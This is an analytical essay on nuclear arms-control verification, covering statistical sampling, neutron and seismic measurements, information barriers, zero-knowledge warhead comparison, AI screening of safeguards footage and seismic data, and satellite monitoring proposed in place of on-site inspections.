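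If an instrument has a systematic error that makes it read slightly low, all of its readings will fall slightly below the operator's figures. Inspectors would see the same pattern if a state had taken 40 g from every container. To tell the two apart, they measure a reference standard with a known content. If the instrument also reads low on the standard, instrument error explains at least part of the difference.

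Honest facilities also produce false alarms. If each measurement had a 1% chance of wrongly flagging a container, 88 measurements at an honest store would produce at least one flag 59% of the time. A flag is therefore a reason to measure again, and the IAEA has follow-up sampling plans for when the original sample contains a defect. The agency may conclude that material is missing only if nobody can explain the discrepancy.

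Much of the material in plants that process powders or liquids can't be listed as separate items. The IAEA checks these plants' accounts by adding receipts to the opening stock and subtracting shipments and the closing stock. The remainder, called material unaccounted for, is rarely zero because of measurement error. Suppose it has a standard deviation of 4 kg, and inspectors investigate only when it exceeds 12 kg. If someone removed 8 kg, the remainder would stay under the threshold about 84% of the time. The agency also tracks the remainder over time, since repeated small losses tend to add up while random errors tend to cancel.

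If the host knew in advance which 88 containers the inspectors would measure, it could make sure those 88 were full, and the results would look the same as those from a store where every container was full. More measurements of the same containers would only make the inspectors more confident in the wrong conclusion. To prevent this, the inspectors have to choose the containers by a draw that the host can neither predict nor influence.

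Samples drawn from an incomplete list can also produce perfect data. Sometimes, though, the gap is obvious because the state has stopped reporting. The IAEA (2026) told its Board of Governors in March that Iran was still giving inspectors access to facilities unaffected by the attacks of June 2025, but had otherwise provided neither the reports nor the access that its safeguards agreement required. Without current reports, inspectors have no up-to-date list to sample from.

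## Repeating a measurement so that a rival accepts it

When two laboratories find the same uranium particles on neighbouring cloths, neither has to take the other's word for it. Measurements of a rival's weapons are harder to repeat because the rival owns the weapon and the building it stands in, and may consider the reading secret. An inspecting state can accept a reading if it can repeat the measurement with its own equipment. If it can't, both it and the host have to trust the instrument.

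### Telling an SS-20 from an SS-25

The banned SS-20 missile and the permitted, longer-range SS-25 both travelled on trucks in sealed canisters, and the Soviet Union planned to turn some of its SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases. American negotiators worried that an SS-25 canister might conceal an SS-20, according to the official inspection history in FAS's *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*.

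Later accounts differ on how alike the SS-20 and SS-25 were. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) calls them "externally identical", while The Moscow Times (2012) describes the SS-25 as slightly larger. The treaty documents fit the newspaper's description better. The State Department's analysis in The White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988) describes only the first stages as outwardly similar. The Soviet Union reported a diameter of 1.79 metres for the SS-20's first stage in the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base* (1987), and the US State Department's *Annex 12 to the Inspection Protocol* of START lists 1.80 metres for the SS-25. The INF Treaty let the Soviet Union keep producing one stage that looked like an SS-20 stage, but not a second. An inspector could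 probably have told the bare missiles apart with a tape measure, but the canister prevented direct measurement.

However, inspectors could detect the warheads from outside the canister. An SS-20 carried up to three warheads and an SS-25 only one. Plutonium emits fast neutrons that pass through the canister wall, and three warheads produce a different level and pattern of neutrons than one does. *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, notes that this measurement was the treaty's only check on the nuclear parts of the weapons.

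The two governments first needed reference readings that both accepted. The *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions* sets out how to get them. The Soviet side presented nine canisters of each type, and the Americans picked two of each. Soviet staff then took the readings while the Americans watched. They measured at 57 points on a half-metre grid beneath each canister, and at 16 more along its top and side. They took two readings at each point, and a third if the first two differed by more than 30%. Afterwards the Americans chose one canister of each type for the Soviet side to open, which confirmed that the references came from the right missiles. Both sides signed the results and kept a copy.

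At later inspections, the team measured up to ten of the grid points and up to four points along the top. The missile passed if every reading was within 50% of the SS-25 reference. Otherwise, the Soviet side had to open the canister. The inspectors also chose one canister to be opened regardless of its readings.

Even a 50% margin could separate the two missiles, because their neutron readings were far apart. If each SS-20 warhead emitted about as many neutrons as the SS-25's single warhead, the SS-20's three warheads would give nearly three times the reference reading. The wide margin made false alarms less likely for genuine SS-25s, and a false alarm did little harm because the next step was to look inside. Neither government ever had to accept or deny a violation based on a neutron count alone.

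A cheat might have evaded this method by putting one warhead on an SS-20 instead of three, which could have brought the missile's readings close to the reference. Inspectors also opened one canister on every visit, but on a base with nine canisters this gave only an 11% chance per visit of finding a single hidden SS-20.

The detector was American. The Soviet Union feared that it might collect information unrelated to the treaty, and the United States feared that Soviet technicians might tamper with it between inspections. The Americans therefore brought three detectors, and the Soviet side chose one to buy and had 30 days to study it before deciding whether to allow the other two. Those two went into tamper-proof containers in a store that neither side could open alone. Soviet technicians could partly dismantle them, but only with Americans present and without damaging them. The Americans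 could then test whether the detectors still worked.

START kept the arrangement. The US State Department's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment* required inspectors to hand over one of each item for the other side to buy or examine. According to Sandia Lab News, the two sides later approved Sandia's detector for START and New START, where inspectors used it to confirm that an object was not nuclear.

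### Measuring explosions at each other's test sites

Inspectors had to take neutron readings beside the missile. Underground nuclear tests shake the ground thousands of kilometres away, so another country can measure them without visiting the test site, but it may misjudge their size.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tonnes of TNT. The treaty then sat unratified in the US Senate amid arguments over Soviet cheating, as Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* recounts. Much of the argument was about geology. Hard, cold rock carries seismic waves better than the hotter, more broken rock under Nevada, so the same explosion registers as larger. Two formulas in common use relate seismic magnitude, m, to yield in kilotons, Y:

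Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y

Semipalatinsk (the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan): m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

A 150-kiloton test has a magnitude of about 5.7 in Nevada and 6.1 at Semipalatinsk. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to the Soviet test would estimate its yield at about 470 kilotons and wrongly report a threefold violation. More stations would not help, because they would all have the same systematic error.

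In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure a nuclear explosion at their test sites, first in Nevada on 17 August and then at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The visiting scientists used their own equipment beside the host's. The American method used a cable in a hole close to the explosive. As the shock wave spread, it crushed the cable from the bottom up, and electronics on the surface timed how fast the cable shortened. A larger explosion drives a faster shock wave, so the timing gives the yield without any seismic formula. Seismic stations also recorded both explosions, which let each side match a distant signal to a yield it had measured close by.

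The experiment was limited to one explosion at each site, which both sides knew about months ahead. The results calibrated only the rock around the hole at each site, and a state that wanted to cheat could have tested elsewhere. The cable method also depends on knowing the properties of the nearby rock. But each side now had readings from its own instruments on the other's territory, and anyone who still alleged a systematic error had to point to it in those readings. The tests led to additional verification measures and to American ratification of the treaty in 1990, according to The Moscow Times (2018).

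### Seismic data that every member state receives

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban nuclear explosions of any size. It is still not in force, but its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, already runs a worldwide network of about 300 monitoring stations. The stations use seismometers, underwater microphones, detectors of very low-frequency sound in the air, and samplers for radioactive particles and gases. They send their data to Vienna, where analysts compile lists of events, and every member state can have both the lists and the raw data. According to the CTBTO, China has its own national data centre, which also hosts one of the network's radionuclide laboratories. The CTBTO leaves it to governments to decide whether a violation has occurred.

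A network of seismic stations in different countries makes it hard to dismiss a recording as a fabrication. The stations add digital signatures to their data, so a recipient can tell if anyone has changed a recording in transit. A government that tampered with a station on its own soil would also have to explain why stations in other countries had recorded something different. Ordinary earthquakes test the equipment continually, since a faulty seismometer's readings soon differ from those of nearby stations.

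Universities and geological surveys publish data from many other seismic stations, so researchers with no government role can often redo an analysis. They did so in 1997, after American officials suspected that a seismic event on 16 August was a Russian nuclear test on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya. An explosion pushes rock outward and makes strong compressional waves, while in an earthquake blocks of rock slide past each other and make strong shear waves. The seismologists Paul Richards and Won-Young Kim compared the two kinds of wave in *Testing the Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* (1997) and found that the event looked like an earthquake. It had also occurred under the Kara Sea, well away from the test site. By November the CIA had accepted that it was not nuclear.

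### The June 2020 dispute

On 6 February 2026, the United States accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw later gave the time as 9:18 GMT and the magnitude as about 2.75, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*.

The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, responded on the day of the accusation. He said the monitoring system had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on the day of the alleged test, and that later detailed analysis had not changed that result (JIIA, *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, 2026). *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026) put the system's detection threshold at about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, cited Floyd's response on 11 February to refute the American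 charge, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

Floyd (2026) added on 17 February that the system had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at the time in question. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that the station that recorded them, PS23, is in Kazakhstan. Floyd's coordinates for the two events are almost 60 km apart, although signals this faint give only a rough position. Both events were far below the 500-tonne level, and Floyd said the data alone could not establish their cause with confidence.

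Floyd's two statements are compatible, but neither supports as much as the governments want. Li treated the absence of an identifiable test as proof that there was no test, but the system could easily fail to identify a real test below 500 tonnes. Yeaw's magnitude measures how much the ground shook but doesn't show the cause.

At magnitude 2.75, the Semipalatinsk seismic formula gives a yield of about 5 tonnes and the Nevada formula about 36. Both formulas come from much larger explosions, so these figures could be well off. They also assume that the explosive was packed tightly in rock. The United States suspects China of decoupling, or setting off a device in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy reaches the rock. In a 1966 American experiment in a Mississippi salt dome, a cavity weakened the signal by a factor of about 70. With a similar reduction, an explosion of roughly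 400 to 2,500 tonnes could produce the same magnitude. The recordings are therefore compatible with a small quarry blast, a minor earthquake or a militarily useful nuclear test.

Independent seismologists who work from the same recordings face the same limit, because they can compare compressional and shear waves only if both stand out from the background noise. The June 2020 signal was only about a fifth as strong as the one from the Kara Sea. AI programs that pick faint signals out of noise might find more recordings of it, but even strong evidence of an explosion would not show whether the device was nuclear or chemical. In *Sprengstoff für die internationale Sicherheit*, a discussion from a German research institute, Rombach and Wirth treat the American accusation as unconfirmed, which seems right on the public evidence. The United States may have stronger classified evidence, but other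 governments cannot repeat an analysis of data they have not seen.

Radioactive gas from the site or a visit to it could show that an explosion was nuclear. The treaty provides for on-site inspections of suspicious events, but only once it is in force, which Baker did not expect to happen. China and the United States have signed the treaty but not ratified it.

On 30 September 2026, the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off conventional explosives underground to improve its detection of low-yield nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, links the experiment to the muffled testing that the United States alleges. The experiment may help American analysts recognise the signals from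 such tests, but it seems less likely to persuade China. China would have more reason to accept a calibration explosion that both countries measured, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1988.

### Instruments that neither side trusts

Seismologists can share their data because a record of ground motion reveals little about a bomb's design. Close measurements of a warhead can reveal much more, since the energies of its gamma rays show which isotopes it contains and a neutron image can show its shape. A treaty that limited warheads themselves, including those in storage, would need a way to confirm that an object was a real warhead without revealing this information to the inspector.

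One answer is an information barrier, a sealed box that holds the detector and a small computer. The computer analyses the measurement and turns on a green light if the object meets the agreed criteria or a red one if it does not. No other information leaves the box. The United Kingdom, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, developed such a device together. It checked for particular isotopes or the ratio between them.

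Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret if the inspector can change the question each time. If an inspector could set a new threshold for the mass of plutonium before each measurement, ten well-chosen thresholds would narrow the possible mass to about a thousandth of the starting range. The two sides therefore have to fix the criteria before the first measurement and limit how often anyone can repeat it.

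The barrier makes authentication much harder. An inspector who sees a full spectrum can notice something odd, but a green light looks the same whether the box measured plutonium or just contains a switch that turns the light green. The host, meanwhile, worries that the box may store or transmit the spectrum.

Random selection can help here too. Suppose the host supplies ten identical devices. The inspectors pick one at random to measure the warhead and take others home to dismantle. The one they used stays with the host because its memory might contain secrets, so the inspectors only take apart devices that have never been near a warhead.

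How well this works depends on how many devices the inspectors dismantle. If they dismantle only one of the other nine, the host does best by rigging five of the ten, which gives it a 28% chance that the inspectors use a rigged device and dismantle an unrigged one. If they dismantle five, the host does best by rigging only one, and its chance of success falls to 10%. Dismantling more would not reduce that further, because the host can always rig one device and the inspectors have a one in ten chance of picking it for the measurement. All of this assumes that the inspectors would recognise a rigged device when they took it apart.

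It is easier to confirm that an object is not a weapon than to confirm that it is one. *Ceci N'est Pas Une Bombe*, by Lepowsky, Kreutle and colleagues, describes a mock inspection that a United Nations research institute staged in March 2023 at a former military site in Menzingen, Switzerland. A visiting team used radiation readings to check stored items that the host had declared non-nuclear. A reading close to the background level contains no information about weapon design, yet the team still kept the output to a minimum, with no spectra and no stored data, according to *Neutron and Gamma Measurements During a Verification Exercise in Switzerland* (2023). A low reading does not prove that an item is non-nuclear, because highly enriched uranium emits few neutrons and thick shielding can hide a stronger source.

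### Comparing warheads without learning their design

In *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a measurement that would never record the secret. They borrowed the idea from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Marbles can illustrate the principle. A host has two closed cups and says that they hold the same number of marbles, but will not say how many. If the number is 30, the host fills each of two buckets with 70. The inspector decides which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts the marbles in each bucket. Both should contain 100. The inspector learns that the cups held the same number of marbles, but not what the number was.

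Suppose the host is lying and the cups hold 30 and 40. The host can prepare buckets of 70 and 60, and both totals will be 100 if the inspector pairs them as the host hopes. If the inspector pairs them the other way, the totals will be 90 and 110. The host escapes detection half the time in one round, but only about once in a thousand times over ten rounds.

For warheads, the host first exposes arrays of gel-filled detectors to neutrons, which leave visible bubbles in the gel. This preloads each array with a photographic negative of the warhead. Where a genuine warhead would add T bubbles, the host preloads N − T, with N the same at every point. The inspector then chooses at random which array goes behind a reference warhead and which goes behind the object under test. The host places each object in turn in a beam of high-energy neutrons, with its array behind it. A genuine warhead brings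 the total to N bubbles at every point, so the finished image is blank.

The blank image is slightly uneven because neutron counts vary at random. If N is 5,000, the typical variation is √5,000, or about 71. Suppose the real warhead adds 1,000 bubbles at one point, so the host preloads 4,000. A dummy that adds 1,400 would bring the total to 5,400, which exceeds the expected 5,000 by more than five times the typical variation. The host's preloaded bubbles vary at random in the same way, so the remaining unevenness contains no information about the warhead.

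The scheme needs no trusted computer, since anyone can count bubbles, but it rests on other assumptions:

- The reference warhead has to be real. If it is a dummy, a second identical dummy will pass. Inspectors could take the reference from a deployed missile that they chose at random, because a state is unlikely to arm its missiles with dummies.
- Warheads of one type have to be nearly identical, and the host has to put each in exactly the same position. A genuine warhead a little out of place would fail the test, and the leftover image would reveal part of its outline. An honest host therefore has more to lose from a mistake than under most inspections.
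- The neutrons have to respond to everything that matters. A neutron image depends mainly on the mass and shape of the material, so a copy made from the wrong isotope of uranium could look very similar unless the detectors also measured neutrons from fission.

The 2014 work was a computer simulation. Philippe, Goldston, Glaser and d'Errico tested the method with real neutrons on arrangements of metal cubes in *A Physical Zero-Knowledge Object-Comparison System for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2016). Their results support the method's physics but don't show whether a weapons laboratory would put a warhead in a foreign inspector's neutron beam.

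### A processor from 1975

In *Vintage Electronics for Trusted Radiation Measurements and Verified Dismantlement of Nuclear Weapons* (2019), Kütt and Glaser kept the computer in the information barrier but replaced the modern processor with a 6502, the chip in the Apple II and other early home computers. Their prototype records gamma radiation from an object, compares it with a stored reference and reports whether the two match.

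The case for using the 6502 chip rests partly on its age. Its designers finished it in 1975 and could hardly have foreseen that anyone would use it to inspect warheads, so they had no reason to hide a function that falsified such measurements. Both sides can buy old chips from dealers around the world instead of depending on one supplier. The 6502 also has only about 3,500 transistors, which are large enough to see under a microscope, and hobbyists have photographed and mapped the whole chip. A processor that runs today's AI models has tens of billions of transistors, too many to examine this way. The 6502 is slow, but comparing two radiation measurements takes little computing power.

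The age of the design protects against tampering by the original manufacturer but not against later counterfeits. Once a government announced that it would use the 6502, a rival could try to slip altered copies into the second-hand market. A microscope would probably expose them, but opening a chip's package to examine it usually ruins the chip, so the two sides would again have to test a random sample and use the rest. Someone could also alter the circuit that turns the detector's electrical pulses into numbers for the processor. Even an unaltered processor would then compare false numbers and turn on the green light.

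## Using AI to screen inspection data

A 6502 processor can compare two radiation measurements, but recognising a fuel container in a photograph takes a trained model with far too many weights for anyone to check one by one. Inspectors have begun to use such models anyway to sort surveillance images, because a person still looks at whatever the software flags. A false alarm takes up a minute or two of that person's time, but a miss is more serious because nobody looks at most of what the software discards.

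### Euratom's camera tool

Euratom applies the European Union's nuclear safeguards, and IAEA inspectors visit the same installations. Cameras record activity between visits, and Euratom staff in Luxembourg have thousands of hours of footage to review. Some facilities also need their images reviewed almost in real time. *Deep Learning for Video Surveillance Review* (Wolfart, Casado Coscolla and Sequeira, 2022) describes this as difficult with the methods then in use.

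In May 2026 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre announced Next Generation Model Trainer, a tool for screening inspection data. According to the centre's *The JRC explains* (2026), it can cut the events that inspectors have to examine from 700 in six months to 11 without missing anything that matters. Euratom is now introducing the tool at installations across the EU.

The 98% reduction measures the work saved, not accuracy, because software that discarded 689 events at random would save just as much. The announcement includes no miss rate and no details of the cameras used in the example.

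*Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that trains a separate model for each camera and each area of interest. Each model combines a general vision model, already trained on other images, with a smaller classifier. The vision model turns a picture into a list of numbers that describes its contents, and the classifier learns from inspectors' examples which lists belong to relevant pictures. Inspectors train only the classifier, which takes far fewer examples than training a whole vision model would.

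The developers validated the tool at the nuclear inspectorates, whose staff also helped to write the paper. This is a sensible way to build something inspectors will use, but a government that distrusted the inspectorates would probably want an outside test as well.

### From labels to a threshold

Suppose inspectors want to use such a tool on a camera above a spent fuel pond. They first decide what the software must never miss, perhaps any movement of a container large enough to hold a fuel assembly. Under a narrower definition, such as a container leaving through the main door, the software would not have to flag one that left through a roof hatch.

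Inspectors then label footage from that camera as relevant or irrelevant. Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez Belenguer and colleagues explain in *Interactive Deep Model Tuning for Surveillance* that labels from other facilities may be of little use because objects and activities differ so much between sites, and that the images are too sensitive to send to an outside contractor. The Euratom tool reduces the labour in two ways. In active learning, the software picks out the images whose labels would help it most, typically the ones it can't yet classify with confidence. In label propagation, it copies an inspector's label to similar images. Propagation saves a lot of time, but it can spread one wrong label to many images.

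Training is quick, but the Joint Research Centre describes the testing that follows as lengthy. The test has to use footage that inspectors have already reviewed and that was not used in training. Even if the software flags all 50 relevant events in the test footage, its true miss rate could still be almost 6%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1%, it would have to flag 299 events without a miss. A camera that records 11 relevant events every six months would take more than 13 years to record that many. Inspectors could stage extra container movements, but the results would apply only to the kinds of movement they staged.

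The model gives each event a score and flags those at or above a threshold the inspectors choose. Suppose the lowest score among the 50 relevant test events was 0.30. A threshold of 0.30 would catch all of them but could miss a future event that looks a little different. Lowering it to 0.10 might leave the inspectors with 60 events to watch instead of 11, which would still save more than 90% of the work. For most safeguards purposes the lower threshold seems better, because the extra false alarms take so little time to review. The inspectors should then test the threshold on new footage, since they chose it to fit the first set.

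### Auditing what the software discarded

Once the tool is in use, inspectors can estimate how many relevant events it misses by watching some of the footage it discards. In the Joint Research Centre's example, they might draw 100 of the 689 discarded events at random and find nothing relevant.

The calculation is the same as for dummies in a plutonium store. If the software had missed 18 relevant events, a random sample of 100 would include none of them about 5.7% of the time. With 19 misses, the chance falls just below 5%. The inspectors can therefore rule out 19 or more misses at 95% confidence, but not 18.

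Eighteen misses would be less than 3% of the discarded events but 62% of the relevant events, even if all 11 events the software flagged were relevant. The table shows how the 62% figure falls with a larger audit that also finds no misses.

| Discarded events audited | Misses that remain possible | Share of relevant events missed, if all 11 flags were right |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18 | 62% |
| 200 | 8 | 42% |
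| 310 | 4 | 27% |
| 535 | 1 | 8% |
| 655 | 0 | 0% |

Watching 655 of the 689 events would defeat the purpose of the software. Auditing a modest number regularly would take less work. If inspectors drew 100 events from each of ten similar six-month periods and never found a relevant one, they could rule out more than 19 misses over the five years. The software would have flagged about 110 events in that time, so it would have missed at most about 15% of the relevant ones, again assuming that every flag was right. This works only if the camera, the model and the facility stay much the same throughout.

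Inspectors can also look at events that scored just below the threshold, where misses are more likely. They shouldn't audit only those, because an unfamiliar kind of movement may get a very low score. If a random sample of 100 events from below the threshold contains one relevant event, the best estimate is that the software missed about seven in all, and the inspectors would have good reason to watch the rest.

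### Missed and false events in test-ban monitoring

AI has a longer record in test-ban monitoring, where researchers have published figures on missed events. The CTBTO's software has to work out which signals at different stations came from the same earthquake or explosion. It often gets this wrong, so analysts review each event it lists.

The older program, Global Association, groups the signals by rules of thumb. A newer one, NET-VISA, uses a statistical model of where events occur, how their signals travel, and how often each station misses a signal or records noise. It then searches for the set of events that best explains what the stations detected.

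*Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) reports that NET-VISA missed 60% fewer events than the older program. In the CTBTO's preliminary tests, Le Bras, Kushida and colleagues (2017) found that matches with events in the analysts' reviewed list rose by 10% and misses fell by 40%. If the 10% means percentage points, the older program missed about a quarter of those events and NET-VISA about 15%. Events that the analysts also missed would not appear in this comparison.

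Since January 2018 the data centre has run NET-VISA alongside the older program, so that analysts can check NET-VISA's suggestions too. *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA* (Ali, Qorbani and colleagues, 2023) found that this added about 4.6% to the number of events in the analysts' bulletin. The gain is much smaller than 40% or 60%, probably because analysts were already finding many of the events that the older program missed. The 4.6% figure is the most useful of the three because it counts extra events that people examined and accepted.

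NET-VISA gave the analysts more candidate events to review, and some did not meet the data centre's criteria. When the CTBTO's staff applied those criteria, NET-VISA's advantage shrank.

False events take up much of the analysts' time. In the data used in *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues, 2026), experts rejected more than 58% of the automatic events. One cause is that the automatic process considers only the stations that detected something, while analysts also consider the stations that didn't. Suppose three stations would each have a 90% chance of detecting a proposed event if it were real, and all three recorded nothing. If their detections are independent, that would happen in only one in a thousand real events, so the proposed event is very probably false.

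Cohen and colleagues turned this reasoning into a few scores that measure how well the data on an event, including the lack of signal at silent stations, fit the physics. A simple classifier then combines the scores. In a simulation, it outperformed standard machine-learning methods in some conditions, particularly with few training examples. An analyst can also see why the classifier rejected an event, which matters if another government later asks for an explanation.

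If another government suspects that the software in Vienna discarded a real test, it can also run different software on the raw recordings. National data centres could do this, and two of Cohen's co-authors work at Israel's. Euratom's footage, by contrast, is confidential, so few people outside the inspectorates could repeat the review.

### Rare violations and concealment

Inspectors have very little footage of real diversions to train a model on. The Euratom tool avoids part of this problem because it looks for relevant activity, such as the movement of a container, and ordinary operations provide examples of such activity. The inspector then decides whether the activity matches the declaration.

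Newer models may need even fewer examples. *FatCat* (Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit from a US national laboratory that uses models trained on both images and text, so a reviewer can search the footage by typing a description. The team processed images from a training exercise overnight and showed the participants the results on the last day. The participants liked the text search, which is encouraging but doesn't show how often it would find the right container.

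Seismologists have a similar shortage of examples. One method compares each new signal with recorded signals from past events nearby. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* points out that this method cannot detect an event in a place with no recorded history. It would therefore be a poor way to look for a nuclear test at a new site.

A model trained for one camera also depends on the room staying the same. Different lighting, a new type of container or a slight knock to the camera could make the old validation results unreliable. Inspectors will notice a burst of false alarms, but they may miss a loss of sensitivity because it only leaves them with fewer events to review. The safest course is to validate the model again after any known change and to audit more of the discarded events for a while. A sudden fall in the number of flags should also prompt a check.

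An operator with something to hide has some control over what the camera records. The operator could make a forbidden movement look like routine maintenance, or repeat a harmless movement many times while inspectors are labelling footage, so that they mark it as irrelevant and the model learns to discard anything similar. Random audits help here too, but the inspector still has to recognise the deception in the footage.

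Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, worry that concealment will improve faster than detection. Commercial AI advances quickly and could help a state hide a weapons programme, while detection tools have tended to improve in bursts after a crisis. In their model, detection starts at 50 and concealment at 20, and they simulate how the gap might close. They chose those values to structure the argument, so the simulations are not evidence of whether or when concealment will overtake detection.

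Their complaint that promising algorithms can go unused for years during validation is easier to check, and it fits NET-VISA fairly well. The system's developers published an early version in 2010. Thirteen years later, *Current Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (Miljanovic Tamarit, 2023) was still describing the system's development, although analysts had been using its suggestions since 2018.

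### What inspectors do with the flags

A tool that finds most relevant events can still leave inspectors worse off if they rely on it too much. Suppose an inspector who watches all 700 events recognises 90% of the relevant ones. If the software flags 95% of the relevant events, the inspector has to recognise about 95% of those to do as well as before. That may be realistic, since the inspector has much more time for each event when reviewing 11 instead of 700.

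Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily, could cancel this benefit. In experiments with simulated flying tasks, people who had an imperfect warning aid missed more of the problems it failed to flag than people who had no aid did. Some also followed its wrong advice when accurate instruments contradicted it. The effect may be weaker in safeguards work, because reviewing footage is slower than flying and inspectors are trained to be suspicious. An inspectorate could test this by adding known false alarms to the review queue and real events to the footage the AI had screened out, without telling reviewers which items they were.

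The IAEA brought 30 outside experts to Vienna in January 2025 to discuss what AI could do for safeguards. The workshop summary, *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, reports that AI already helps the agency review surveillance footage and decide which public information to read first, but that AI "cannot replace IAEA analysts and inspectors nor recommend safeguards conclusions". The experts advised the agency to start small, keep people in control, check the quality of AI outputs throughout a system's life, and consider smaller models built for one task. A disclaimer attributes the views to the participants, so they are not formal policy, though the agency planned to use the workshop in writing its internal rules on AI.

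Some of the technical reasons in the summary may not last. For example, it describes AI as only generating patterns from data, without reasoning, but models have improved a great deal since it was written. Accountability is a better reason for leaving conclusions to people, because an official has to be able to explain and defend a finding when a government disputes it.

The IAEA discussed AI again at its safeguards symposium in November 2026, where the *Scientific Programme* included the deployment of AI and the oversight of AI tools over their lifetime. The agency had nearly 1,400 cameras to maintain in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), which gives no results from AI tools. Schiff and Ashtakala's *The NPT can't ignore emerging technologies anymore* (January 2026) described many of the agency's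 AI projects as still at an early stage.

Leaving the conclusion to a person is also harder than it sounds. If the software discards 689 events and the inspector finds the other 11 harmless, the inspector will report that the footage shows nothing suspicious. The inspector draws that conclusion but relies on the software for 98% of the events. A report of a suspicious movement depends much less on the software, because the inspector can show the footage to the state concerned. An all-clear is reliable only if the software misses few suspicious events, and the state's rivals cannot judge that unless the inspectorate publishes its tests and audits.

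## Replacing inspectors' access with AI and remote sensing

Euratom inspectors who doubt their camera software can go to the plant and check. Two proposals from autumn 2025 would rely on AI where inspectors have no right of access. The first would monitor US and Russian nuclear forces by satellite, without New START's inspections. The second, which President Trump announced at the United Nations, would verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has never had inspectors.

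### Opening silos for satellites

In *Inspections without Inspectors*, Morić and Korda (2025) take Russia's refusal to admit inspectors as given and ask how much Russia and the United States could verify without them. They propose an interim agreement under which the two countries would keep New START's limits, resume their exchanges of data and notifications, and use satellites for the remaining verification. The agreement could be a treaty or an informal political arrangement, which would need no ratification and might be easier for China and others to join. SALT II, a 1979 US-Soviet agreement, is a precedent. The US Senate never ratified it, but both governments observed it until 1986 and relied mainly on satellites and other intelligence to check each other's compliance.

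National technical means work as long as the monitored state does not interfere. The "cooperative technical means" that Morić and Korda propose would require that state to help. For example, the monitoring state could choose a silo, and the monitored state would open it while a satellite passes overhead.

| Weapons | What the owner would do | What a satellite could check | What would stay hidden |
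|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos | Open a chosen silo in an agreed time window | The number of silos and perhaps whether a missile is inside | Whether the object inside is a missile or a decoy |
| Missiles on submarines | Open the hatches in port | The number of launch tubes and perhaps whether they are loaded | The contents of the tubes once the hatches close |
| Mobile launchers | Mark the launchers and display them at their base | The number at the base | Launchers on patrol or in undeclared buildings |
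| Heavy bombers | Paint a code on the wings or fuselage | The number, type and location | The weapons available to them |
| Warheads on a missile | Take the nose cone off a chosen missile | The number of reentry vehicles | Which of them are nuclear |
| Warheads in storage | Stop undeclared heavy traffic at the site | Traces of vehicles | The number of warheads inside |

Satellites are best at finding new silos. An American Minuteman silo is about 24 metres deep, and digging one produces some 1,100 cubic metres of earth. In 2021, several teams of analysts outside government found hundreds of new silos in northern China within two months. Satellites can also watch the few known buildings where mobile launchers, submarines and bombers are assembled. This would be weaker than stationing inspectors at the gate, as the United States once did at the Votkinsk missile factory, because a satellite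 photographs the exit only when it passes.

It is harder to tell whether a silo is loaded. Each pixel covers about 30 cm of ground in the sharpest images that companies widely sell. In one such image of a submarine with its hatches open, Morić and Korda could not tell whether five bumps were missile canisters or water seals. American spy satellites take sharper images. In August 2019 Trump posted a classified picture of a failed Iranian launch, and amateurs worked out that the satellite's resolution was 10 cm or better. Morić and Korda think this would be enough to check a silo in good weather, unless the owner had put a convincing decoy inside. But governments rarely release such images, even though they are the evidence most likely to settle a dispute.

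Both sides would also need satellite images more often than every 12 hours, including at night and through cloud, because loading a Russian SS-18 missile takes about 12 hours. A satellite that passed once every 24 hours would catch only half of the loadings that began at random times, and a cheat who knew its orbit could always avoid it. Morić and Korda cite simulations in which commercial satellites alone pass often enough.

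### Counting warheads from above

Morić and Korda propose that the host country uncover a missile's reentry vehicles outdoors while a satellite passes, with no inspectors there to watch the preparations. A reentry vehicle is roughly half a metre wide at its base, so it would span about five pixels at a resolution of 10 cm and fewer than two at 30 cm. The 10 cm image would probably be sharp enough to count the vehicles.

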